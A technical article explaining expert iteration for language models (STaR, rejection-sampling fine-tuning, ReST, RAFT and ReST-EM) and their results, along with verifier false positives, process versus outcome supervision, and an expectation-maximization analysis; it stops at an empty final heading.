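# Training a language model on its own verified and revised answers: expert iteration, its plateaus, its errors and its effect on diversity

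## What is the loop, and what is it meant to replace?

Expert iteration is a method for training a language model on its own answers. The model answers a set of problems, a check accepts some of the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Researchers use the method mostly where a program can do the checking, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or code that comes with tests. People still supply the problems and the answer key, but the method is attractive because they don't have to read the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

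A *round* is one cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning* adjusts an already trained model so that it gives higher probability to a set of example texts. The *generator* is the language model that produces answers and is retrained in each round. The *verifier* accepts or rejects each answer, and can be an answer key, unit tests, a proof checker, a second trained model or the generator itself. A *revision* is a new attempt written with extra information, such as the failed attempt, feedback on it, a reflection or the correct answer.

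### One round on one problem

In a word problem, for example, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 17. How many pencils remain? The answer in the key is 43.

The generator produces "5 × 12 = 60, and 60 − 17 = 53". The verifier, a few lines of code that compare the last number with the answer key, rejects this. A program then builds a prompt from the question, the failed attempt and a note that the answer was wrong. From this prompt the generator produces "5 × 12 = 60, and 60 − 17 = 43", and the verifier accepts it.

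The round adds one pair to the training set, consisting of the original question and the revised answer, and leaves out the failed attempt and the note. If x is the question and y the accepted answer, fine-tuning raises log p(y | x), even though the generator drew y from p(y | x, failed attempt, note). This change of prompt makes the round useful. It is a case of *distillation*, training a model to produce directly what it, or another model, could produce only with extra help. A real round does this for thousands of problems at once.

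If the first attempt had been right, the program would have stored it without revision. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) means sampling many answers to each problem, keeping the accepted ones and fine-tuning on them, usually for a single round.

Revision in a real system works much like the pencil example. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) traces a game in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, in which a model proposed the plan "go east, open chest, take spork". The chest was already open, so the second command failed. An external validator returned the position of the failed command and a list of commands that would have worked. The model's next plan used two of those commands and reached the goal. This plan had to pass the same validator as the first, so the model never approved its own work.

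That loop ends when a plan is accepted and does not train the model. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Shi and colleagues, adds training. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes an adaptation of this method in which the model writes a reflection on its failure and tries again with the reflection in the prompt. If the retry succeeds, the model trains on it with the reflection removed from the prompt.

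### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The verifier in the pencil example used an *outcome check*, which tests only the final result. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked with MATH, a dataset of hard mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check, so outcome supervision needed no people. They saw no simple way to automate feedback on the steps, so they relied on human labellers.

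An outcome check can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which for a worked solution includes a right final number reached by wrong reasoning. If a generator writes "5 × 12 = 50, and 50 − 7 = 43", it has made two mistakes that cancel, and the verifier accepts the solution because 43 matches the answer key. A *false negative* is a right answer that the verifier rejects, for instance because the generator wrote "forty-three" and the code looks for digits.

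Step labels carry more information than outcome labels only when a solution is wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that for a correct solution, both kinds of label imply that every step is right. For an incorrect one, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where it is. The researchers trained *reward models*, which score solutions, on each kind of label and used each model to pick the best of many sampled solutions. On questions from exams newer than the pre-training data, the step-trained model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. The models' training sets differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment on identical solutions. The generator stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments tested only the choice among answers and don't settle what happens when a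 generator trains on the chosen ones.

### What a step label costs

For that study, labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They produced 1,085,590 labels over 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions remained after filtering. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Further control questions mixed into the work caught labellers whose quality declined.

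Annotating solutions is not trivial even when the problems are easier. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, and kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The answer to one of these problems takes one to four tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes), while a full worked solution takes hundreds.

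Human annotation takes much longer on hard problems. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, including three rounds of review. This is about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, reports about 10 minutes and 2 US dollars per annotated question. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, but they give a sense of the range.

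Expert iteration multiplies the work of checking solutions by hand. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, or roughly 683,000 solutions in a round. A person who spent one minute on each would need over 11,000 hours, and the next round would need checking too, because the retrained model makes new mistakes.

Nobody labels on that scale, so one option is to label a sample by hand, train a process reward model on it, and use that model to score everything else. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such a verifier is itself a learned model, so it reintroduces the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that automatic checks had removed. Those checks are the ones used in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which is online training on outcomes that a program can check.

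Another way is to manufacture the step labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) does so by sampling. From a partial solution that ends at step t, a model writes N continuations, and the label for step t is the fraction of them that reach the reference answer:

label(t) = (continuations that reach the reference answer) / N

If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning on such labels, which were made without annotators, raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school set GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. But the label estimates whether a step can lead to the right answer, and Pandit and colleagues stress that this differs from the step being correct. The labels also depend on how accurately the final answers are checked. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, add that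 the method needs problems with checkable answers, which rules out proofs and scientific derivations.

### The hope behind filtering and revising

Expert iteration skips the step labels. Both kinds of supervision agree on a correct solution. If right answers came only from right steps, every solution that passed an answer check would be a fully labelled positive example, and producing it would take only compute. Revision adds examples from problems the generator first got wrong.

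*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the loop for language models, explicitly assumes that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. This is surely true on average, but a replacement for step labels would need a stronger assumption. Uesato and colleagues found that answer-only training could match the final accuracy of training on human solutions, but with more faulty reasoning behind the answers.

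The main theorem of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) is that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. The theorem also assumes that the training data already cover the parts of the problem that a good solution passes through, and a generator that never gets near a solution to a hard problem does not supply such data. I read the result as removing an objection in principle to learning from outcomes alone, while leaving open how well it works in practice.

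### A slow expert and a fast apprentice

Expert iteration takes its name and structure from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a program trained to play Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The *expert* is a tree search, which is far slower but plays better. It plays out thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move.

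Each iteration has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which yields a set of board positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and works out what to play there.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The search takes the new apprentice as its guide to promising moves, and this produces a stronger expert for the next iteration.

The fourth step distinguishes the method from plain imitation, in which a network can at best match a fixed teacher. In the Hex experiments, a network trained on the moves of an ordinary tree search was about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the same kind of network guided the search, the combination beat the ordinary search in 97% of games, whereas a search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%. The final program started with only the rules and won 75.3% of its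 games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, with each program using 10,000 search iterations. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same idea to Go with far more computation.

Anthony and colleagues also identify two factors that determine how fast the apprentice learns. The first is the gap in strength between the apprentice and the improved expert, which limits how much the new apprentice can gain in that iteration. If the expert plays no better than the apprentice, there is nothing to gain by imitating it. The second is how close the new apprentice comes to the expert's strength.

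### What plays the expert in a language model

Most language-model versions of the loop don't use a search tree. Uesato and colleagues describe the loop as two alternating operations: *policy improvement*, which produces better outputs than the model would on its own, and *distillation*, which trains the model to imitate them. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the generator.) Sampling outputs and filtering them is enough for policy improvement. Robotics researchers use the same method. For example, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) collects its demonstrations with a search that picks the best of 100 candidates.

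A little arithmetic shows how strong this expert is. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ten attempts contain at least one correct answer 89% of the time. The filter finds that answer, so the "expert" solves the problem far more often than the "apprentice" does. With p = 0.01, ten attempts contain a correct answer only about 10% of the time. The filter can't help when p = 0, because no attempt is ever correct, or when p = 1, because every attempt already is.

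Researchers call this probability *pass@k* and usually average it over a set of problems. *Coverage* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many samples. If a model gets 256 tries at each of 100 problems and solves 85 of them at least once, its coverage is 85%.

Revision plus a filter is the other substitute for search. The extra information in the prompt makes success more likely on problems that plain sampling rarely solves, and the verifier again determines which answers to keep. The drawback is that the accepted answers come from a prompt the model will not have in use. Training data are *on-policy* when they come from the current model under its normal prompt, for example when this round's generator answers the pencil question alone. They are *off-policy* when they come from an older model, another model or a different prompt, for example when the same generator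 answers with its failed attempt in the prompt.

Tree search in Hex can run from any position, because the rules of the game decide who has won. An answer-key filter is a more limited expert, because it works only on problems whose answers have already been written down. It is available during training but not for new questions, which the generator must answer using what it has learned by then.

How far the loop can replace people who label steps depends on why its gains level off, what happens to the verifier's mistakes over successive rounds, and whether the outputs lose variety. Zelikman and colleagues saw plain filtering stall because problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to its training. When the verifier accepts a flawed solution, that solution becomes a training example, and the next generator is more likely to write it again. A *systematic verifier error*, one that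 the verifier repeats on the same kind of output, looks more dangerous than errors that occur independently each time, because it pushes every round in the same direction. The solutions that a model already writes most often also dominate the accepted set, so pass@1 could rise while coverage falls.

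## How do STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM work, and what did they achieve?

Researchers developed the basic forms of expert iteration for language models in 2022 and 2023. In STaR (2022), the model writes one solution per problem and retries the problems it got wrong with the correct answer as a hint. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT, 2023) samples a hundred solutions per problem and trains once, while ReST-EM (2023) samples dozens and repeats the process for a few rounds. The models were weak by present standards, and the one used in STaR solved only about 3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K before training. The absolute scores are now outdated, but the comparisons between versions of each method are still useful.

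### STaR, line by line

STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten problems with written-out solutions, which Zelikman and colleagues call *rationales*. These ten examples precede every question as a *few-shot prompt*, which leads the model to write a rationale before it answers, so people don't have to write rationales for the thousands of other problems.

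Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes one rationale and one answer for every problem. It uses *greedy decoding*, which means that it always picks the most probable next token.
2. A program adds the correct answer to each question as a hint, and the model writes a second rationale and answer.
3. The program keeps each rationale from step 1 that ends in the correct answer.
4. Where the answer in step 1 was wrong, the program keeps the hinted rationale, provided that it ends in the correct answer. It stores this rationale with the original question and leaves out the hint.
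5. Fine-tuning on everything kept starts from the original pretrained model. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each round builds a new training set with at most one example per problem, so a problem that the model solves in round three but fails in round four can drop out.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new problems. Each round therefore influenced the next only through the rationales it contributed. They also kept early training short, with 40 steps in the first round and 20% more in each later one.

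### Rationalization

Zelikman and colleagues call steps 2 and 4 *rationalization*. It is a kind of revision in which the extra information given to the model is the correct answer. In the pencil problem, the prompt would contain that answer, 43, instead of the failed attempt and the note that it was wrong.

Hints add problems to the training set that the model couldn't solve unaided, which is where plain filtering stalls. The effect was clearest in addition, where the model wrote out each sum digit by digit. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. One round with rationalization raised its accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

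A hint can also replace the reasoning it is supposed to prompt. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted examples in the training data to keep the model able to use hints. In one example from these runs, the model had to say where a man might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at an airport but then answered "train station", and an outcome check accepts this rationale because the answer matches the key.

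### What STaR achieved on GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (few-shot prompt with rationales) | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

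STaR's best result on CommonsenseQA nearly equals the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without the written-out steps.

Rationalization helped much more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA it raised the share of training questions with an accepted rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%, while on GSM8K hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training problems. This is probably because the final number of a word problem reveals little about the calculations behind it, whereas even a weak model can easily write a sentence supporting a given option. The run with rationalization also lasted ten more rounds, so the 0.6-point gain on GSM8K may come partly from longer training.

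The accepted rationales for CommonsenseQA must include some lucky guesses, because a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. To test whether the explanations improved, Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one. This is modest evidence that the filter selects for better explanations, although asking readers which rationale they prefer is a much less strict test than checking each step.

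### Why more random sampling made STaR worse

Zelikman and colleagues also tested a simpler way to solve more of the training problems, which was to sample each one several times instead of using rationalization. This requires some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. Models trained on answers sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 were consistently worse than those from the plain loop, which used neither hints nor extra samples.

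They attributed this to correct answers with incorrect reasoning, which higher temperatures made much more common. In the addition task, the written-out digits became meaningless and the model stopped improving. On a multiple-choice test, the problem can grow quickly with the number of samples. Ten random guesses among five options include the correct one about 89% of the time, so guessing alone would add a worthless rationale for nearly every question.

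The problem is worse with two options, and Zelikman and colleagues list yes-or-no decisions among the settings where STaR struggles. STaR also failed to help in a later experiment with two options. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two responses people prefer, keeping only the rationales that led to the right verdict. Accuracy was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after. It rose to 73.9% when they also used the rejected rationales, with a method that trains a model to prefer one text over another.

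The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RFT drops the hints and relies on many samples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K, whose 7,473 training problems come with human-written solutions. The procedure runs once:

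1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the human-written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from this fine-tuned model, at temperature 0.7.
3. Discard every solution with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. A program evaluates each equation to find the latter.
4. Extract the list of equations from each remaining solution, and keep one solution per distinct list.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions and fine-tune the pretrained model on the combined set.

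Step 4 is meant to collect different ways of solving the same problem. For the pencil problem, one solution might compute 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 17 = 43. Another might set aside one full box, then compute 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43. Both would stay in the set, but a hundred solutions with the same equations in different words would count as one. Equations that differ only in order, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, count as different, on the view that a model cannot learn from a single solution that the order doesn't matter.

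The calculation check in step 3 catches some errors that an outcome check misses. It would reject the earlier false positive "5 × 12 = 50, and 50 − 7 = 43", because the first equation is false. But it doesn't test whether an equation fits the story, as one of the accepted solutions that Yuan and colleagues print shows. In the problem, a language class has 8 students and 8 more join. A quarter of the newcomers drop out, and then 2 more students leave. The solution subtracts a quarter of all 16 students and leaves out the 2 who left afterwards. These two mistakes cancel, so the solution reaches the correct answer of 12, and it passes the calculation check because every equation is true.

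### RFT by model size

RFT improved the four smaller models by similar amounts but did not improve the largest. "Supervised" in the table means fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone.

| Model | Supervised | RFT | Correct solutions per problem, out of 100 | Distinct equation lists per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
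| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had largely memorized the human solutions in step 1 and repeated them in step 2, so the new training set added little to the old one. They argue that the number of distinct solutions drives the gain. In support, training on all of the roughly 400,000 correct samples gave about the same accuracy as training on the 47,000 left after removing duplicates.

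Sampling more solutions from one model had quickly diminishing returns. When the number of samples per problem rose from 12 to 100, LLaMA-7B produced more than twice as many distinct solutions, but its accuracy increased only from 41.6% to 41.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only distinct solutions matter.

Pooling the samples of the four smaller models worked better. It gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem and raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. Yuan and colleagues credit the greater variety of solutions, but the pool also gave the weakest model solutions written by stronger ones. LLaMA2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points over RFT on its own samples, while LLaMA-7B gained 7.6. Some of the benefit therefore looks like distillation from better models. The name RFT is now used for distillation too. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes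 RFT as sampling from a teacher model such as GPT-4, so a reported gain from "RFT" doesn't necessarily mean that a model improved by training on its own output.

The method takes little compute compared with pretraining. For LLaMA-7B, sampling took about 10 GPU hours and fine-tuning on the pooled data took about 9, while the original pretraining took roughly 82,000.

### ReST and RAFT

Two other methods from 2023 use a trained model as the verifier. The model scores each output instead of marking it right or wrong, which extends the loop to tasks without an answer key.

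*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of self-training to translation. A "Grow" step samples many translations of each sentence from the model and adds them to the human translations. An "Improve" step then fine-tunes the model on every translation that scores above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, because sampling takes the most compute. Each one raises the threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9, and continues training the same model on the smaller, higher-scoring set that remains. The human translations stay in the training data to keep the model from drifting too far.

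On a German–English test, the average score rose from 70.9 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 with a second Grow step. The model that chose the training data also gave these scores, which inflates them, but human raters also preferred the new translations to those of the supervised baseline.

*RAFT*, or "reward ranked fine-tuning" (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), samples K responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the current model on those responses. Only the ranking within a prompt matters, so the method does not depend on the scale of the scores. But because there is no score threshold, every prompt contributes a training example, even when all K responses are poor.

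### ReST-EM, line by line

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. The suffix "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates two steps in a similar way. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and on 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, a set that comes with tests for each program. A round runs as follows:

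1. The current model samples 32 solutions to each MATH problem or 64 to each APPS problem, at temperature 0.7 and with a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. The verifier compares each MATH answer with the key, or runs each program on its tests, and discards the failures.
3. The program keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would fill most of the training set.
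4. Fine-tuning on the kept solutions starts from the base model and stops when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops rising.

ReST-EM does not train on human-written solutions. It also leaves out rationalization. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased false positives. They give no figure, but the observation fits the train-station example. A hint makes the right final answer easy to produce, so a match with the key is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound.

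Sampling without hints leaves more problems unsolved. Singh and colleagues found at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems, so roughly a third contributed no training examples.

RFT and ReST-EM sampled at a higher temperature than STaR, which got worse at 0.7. Neither tested this disagreement directly. The most likely explanation is that stronger models more often reach the right answer by sound reasoning, so lucky guesses make up less of what passes the filter. It is also harder to guess a numerical answer or pass a program's tests by chance than to guess the answer to a question with five options.

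### Gains on MATH and APPS

Singh and colleagues report that ReST-EM improved test accuracy on MATH by 5.94% for PaLM 2-S and 6.34% for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it improved accuracy by 5.6% for PaLM 2-S*, a version of the smaller model, and 6.4% for PaLM 2-L. The larger model gained slightly more, whereas the largest model in the RFT experiments gained nothing. One difference is that ReST-EM begins by sampling from the base model, while RFT first trains its sampler on human solutions to the same problems, and the 33B model seems to have lost its variety during that training. MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, so the larger model had more left to learn.

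Singh and colleagues found that training on model-written solutions gave higher test accuracy than training on human-written ones. They compared the two on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that had a correct model-written solution, using one solution per problem, with the model-written one chosen at random. They suggest that model-written solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. The smaller model did better still when it trained on the larger model's solutions, which covered more of the problems.

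This comparison suggests only that accepted samples can replace human-written *solutions*. The STaR, RFT and ReST-EM results don't show how much human labels on each step would have added, because none of the experiments included a rival model trained with such labels.

The training did not visibly reduce accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and the model trained on MATH also improved on GSM8K. The largest gains on MATH came on problems that the base model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

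### How much the later rounds added

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added a little on MATH, but the second round on APPS made the model worse, both on APPS and on HumanEval, another programming test, even though accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round on both datasets. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as MATH.

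If most of the gain comes from the first round, a single larger round might do as well as several. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH by sampling three times as many solutions per problem from the base PaLM 2-L and training once. Accuracy reached 40.3%, against 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds therefore beat one by 1.6 points with the same total number of samples per problem, presumably because the improved model wrote better solutions or solved new problems. In a related test, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attribute to chance variation between training runs. They could not do the repeated runs needed to measure that variation, so the size of the small advantage from further rounds is uncertain.

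Singh and colleagues also checked whether the model had become more accurate but less varied. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. PaLM 2-L scored higher after training at every k they tried, typically with the largest gain at k = 1. Under *majority voting*, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts, its accuracy on MATH rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. A model that had merely learned to repeat one answer to each question would gain little from voting. A single answer from the trained model was still less reliable than the best of many, so training had captured only part of the improvement available from sampling many answers and filtering them.

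### The design choices side by side

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's model by training PaLM 2-S* both ways on APPS. The two versions did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted version was substantially better on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. Continuing seems to fit a model more closely to its training problems. *ReST-RL* (2025), which combines this kind of filtering with online reinforcement learning, still starts each round from the previous round's model.

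| Method | Samples per problem | Kept per problem | Fine-tuning starts from | Correct answer as a hint | Human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, greedy | At most 1 | Original model | Yes, after a failure | About ten, in the prompt |
| RFT | 100, temperature 0.7 | One per distinct equation list | Pretrained model, single round | No | All, in the training set |
| ReST | Many | All above a rising threshold | Previous model | No | In the training set |
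| RAFT | K | The highest-scoring one | Current model | No | None in the loop |
| ReST-EM | 32 (MATH) or 64 (APPS), temperature 0.7 | At most 10 | Base model | No | A few, in the prompt |

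## What does one round do to the model's distribution?

For any question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. A round of expert iteration takes the probability from the answers the verifier rejects and divides it among those it accepts. The mathematics of this change helps explain why ReST-EM made most of its gains in the first round.

### Conditioning on acceptance

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the generator responds to question x with the text y, reasoning included. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. If a program samples from the generator and keeps only the accepted answers, the kept answers follow the distribution

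q(y | x) = p(y | x) r(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(x, y)

Z(x) is the total probability of all accepted answers, which is the model's *pass rate* on that question. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities in q add up to 1. The distribution q is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance.

Suppose the generator solves the pencil problem by computing 60 − 17 with probability 0.15, solves it by setting aside a full box with probability 0.05, and gets it wrong with probability 0.80. The pass rate is 0.2, so q gives the two methods probabilities of 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The first method is three times as likely as the second both before and after filtering.

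Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that q is the closest to the original model of all distributions that always pass the verifier. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)], which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here it equals −log Z(x), so the model has further to move on problems with low pass rates. For the pencil problem, the divergence is about 1.61.

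Flawed solutions keep their share too. If a quarter of the accepted answers reach 43 through two mistakes that cancel, a quarter of the answers drawn from q will do the same. Filtering raises the pass rate without favouring sound reasoning among the accepted answers, which is what a person labelling the steps could do. (With a faulty verifier the formula is the same, but r marks what the verifier accepts and not what is correct.)

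Fine-tuning then fits the model to q. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over the accepted answers. This average equals KL(q ‖ p_θ) plus a constant, so it is lowest when p_θ matches q, provided the network can represent q.

Changing the sampling or the filtering changes the target. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that the product of the sampling distribution and the weight on each sample determines what fine-tuning fits. RFT keeps one solution per distinct equation list, so if its hundred samples include both pencil methods, the target gives each method a probability of one half. Adding a hint to the prompt changes the sampling distribution from p(y | x) to p(y | x, hint), which may favour quite different solutions.

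### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh and colleagues derive the same update from expectation-maximization, a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The aim is to make acceptance as likely as possible, and the hidden part is the answer that the generator writes. Let O = 1 stand for the event that the verifier accepts. The quantity to raise is the log of the pass rate,

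log P(O = 1 | x) = log Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly. But the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). For any distribution q that covers only accepted answers, this gives a lower bound:

log P(O = 1 | x) ≥ Σ_y q(y | x) log [p_θ(y | x) / q(y | x)] = −KL(q ‖ p_θ)

The algorithm raises the bound in two alternating steps:

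1. In the *E-step*, the model stays fixed and q changes. The best choice is the conditioned distribution above, which makes the bound equal to the log pass rate. Sampling and filtering approximate this step.
2. In the *M-step*, q stays fixed and the weights change to raise the bound. This is fine-tuning on the accepted answers.

After the E-step, the bound equals the log pass rate, so an M-step that raises the bound also raises the log pass rate.

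This guarantee covers only the sum over the training problems. The pass rate on a particular problem can still fall, and the guarantee does not extend to new problems, as ReST-EM's second round on APPS showed. It also requires the new model to fit q at least as well as the model that produced the samples. ReST-EM does not ensure this, because it restarts from the base model each round and stops training early.

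The samples may also represent q badly. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) argues that the usual sampling procedure approximates the E-step too coarsely, because hard problems need many more samples. At a pass rate of 1%, getting one accepted answer takes 100 samples on average.

### Why an exact second round changes nothing

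Suppose the first round fitted q exactly. The second round would then condition q on acceptance, but q contains only accepted answers, so r(x, y) is 1 wherever q(y | x) is above zero. The new pass rate is 1, and

q(y | x) r(x, y) / 1 = q(y | x)

In the pencil example, the second round starts from probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and has nothing to discard. With unlimited samples and exact fitting, one round would therefore bring the pass rate to 100% on every training problem that the model can solve at all. (This assumes sampling at temperature 1, because a lower temperature would concentrate the distribution further in each round.)

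If the pass rate is zero, the formula divides by zero and there is no accepted answer to train on. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that even sophisticated reinforcement learning can't overcome this if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but if the pass rate is one in a million, 32 samples will almost always contain no accepted answer.

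Later rounds can therefore help only because real rounds fall short of the ideal. Each round draws a finite number of samples, so a new round may find a solution that the last one missed by chance. The model also fits those samples imperfectly, so one round might raise a pass rate from 20% to 50%, and the next could raise it further. Training on one problem can also make another solvable, as when GPT-J had to learn to add shorter numbers before it could add longer ones. Better fitting and transfer between problems may explain why three rounds of ReST-EM did slightly better than one larger round.

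### A model that improves over many rounds

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified setting in which imperfect fitting makes later rounds useful. Each solution is a series of steps, such as 1+2+3+4 → 3+3+4 → 6+4 → 10, and the model writes each line using only the one before it.

Their simplest case has two questions, two steps and two options at each step. Suppose the model chooses the right option 60% of the time. It reaches the right answer if both steps are right (36%) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel (16%). The verifier accepts 52% of the solutions, and about 69% of those have both steps right.

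After training, the model takes each step correctly 69% of the time. It can't copy the accepted solutions exactly, because it would have to make a second mistake whenever it had made a first, and it can't tell from the current line whether an earlier step was wrong. The pass rate therefore rises only to 57% in this round. It reaches 72% and 93% in the next two. Chang and colleagues prove that the pass rate approaches 100% and that solutions with wrong steps disappear from the training data.

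The proof assumes that the model can't condition on the whole solution. A model that could would be able to fit the accepted set exactly. Its pass rate would be 100% after one round, but 31% of its solutions would still contain two cancelling mistakes, and no later round would remove them. Real language models do condition on the whole solution, but they also reuse what they learn about a step across problems. They may therefore get some of the same benefit, though the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

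The theorem also requires a starting model that does better than random guessing at every step, or at all steps but one. If two steps start at chance, the theory predicts no progress. Chang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on small tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. With two steps at chance, the pass rate rose somewhat but did not get near its maximum. They attribute the rise to GPT-2 giving extra probability to the most common training examples, whereas the theory assumes that the model matches the frequencies in its training data.

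### The first step as a policy gradient

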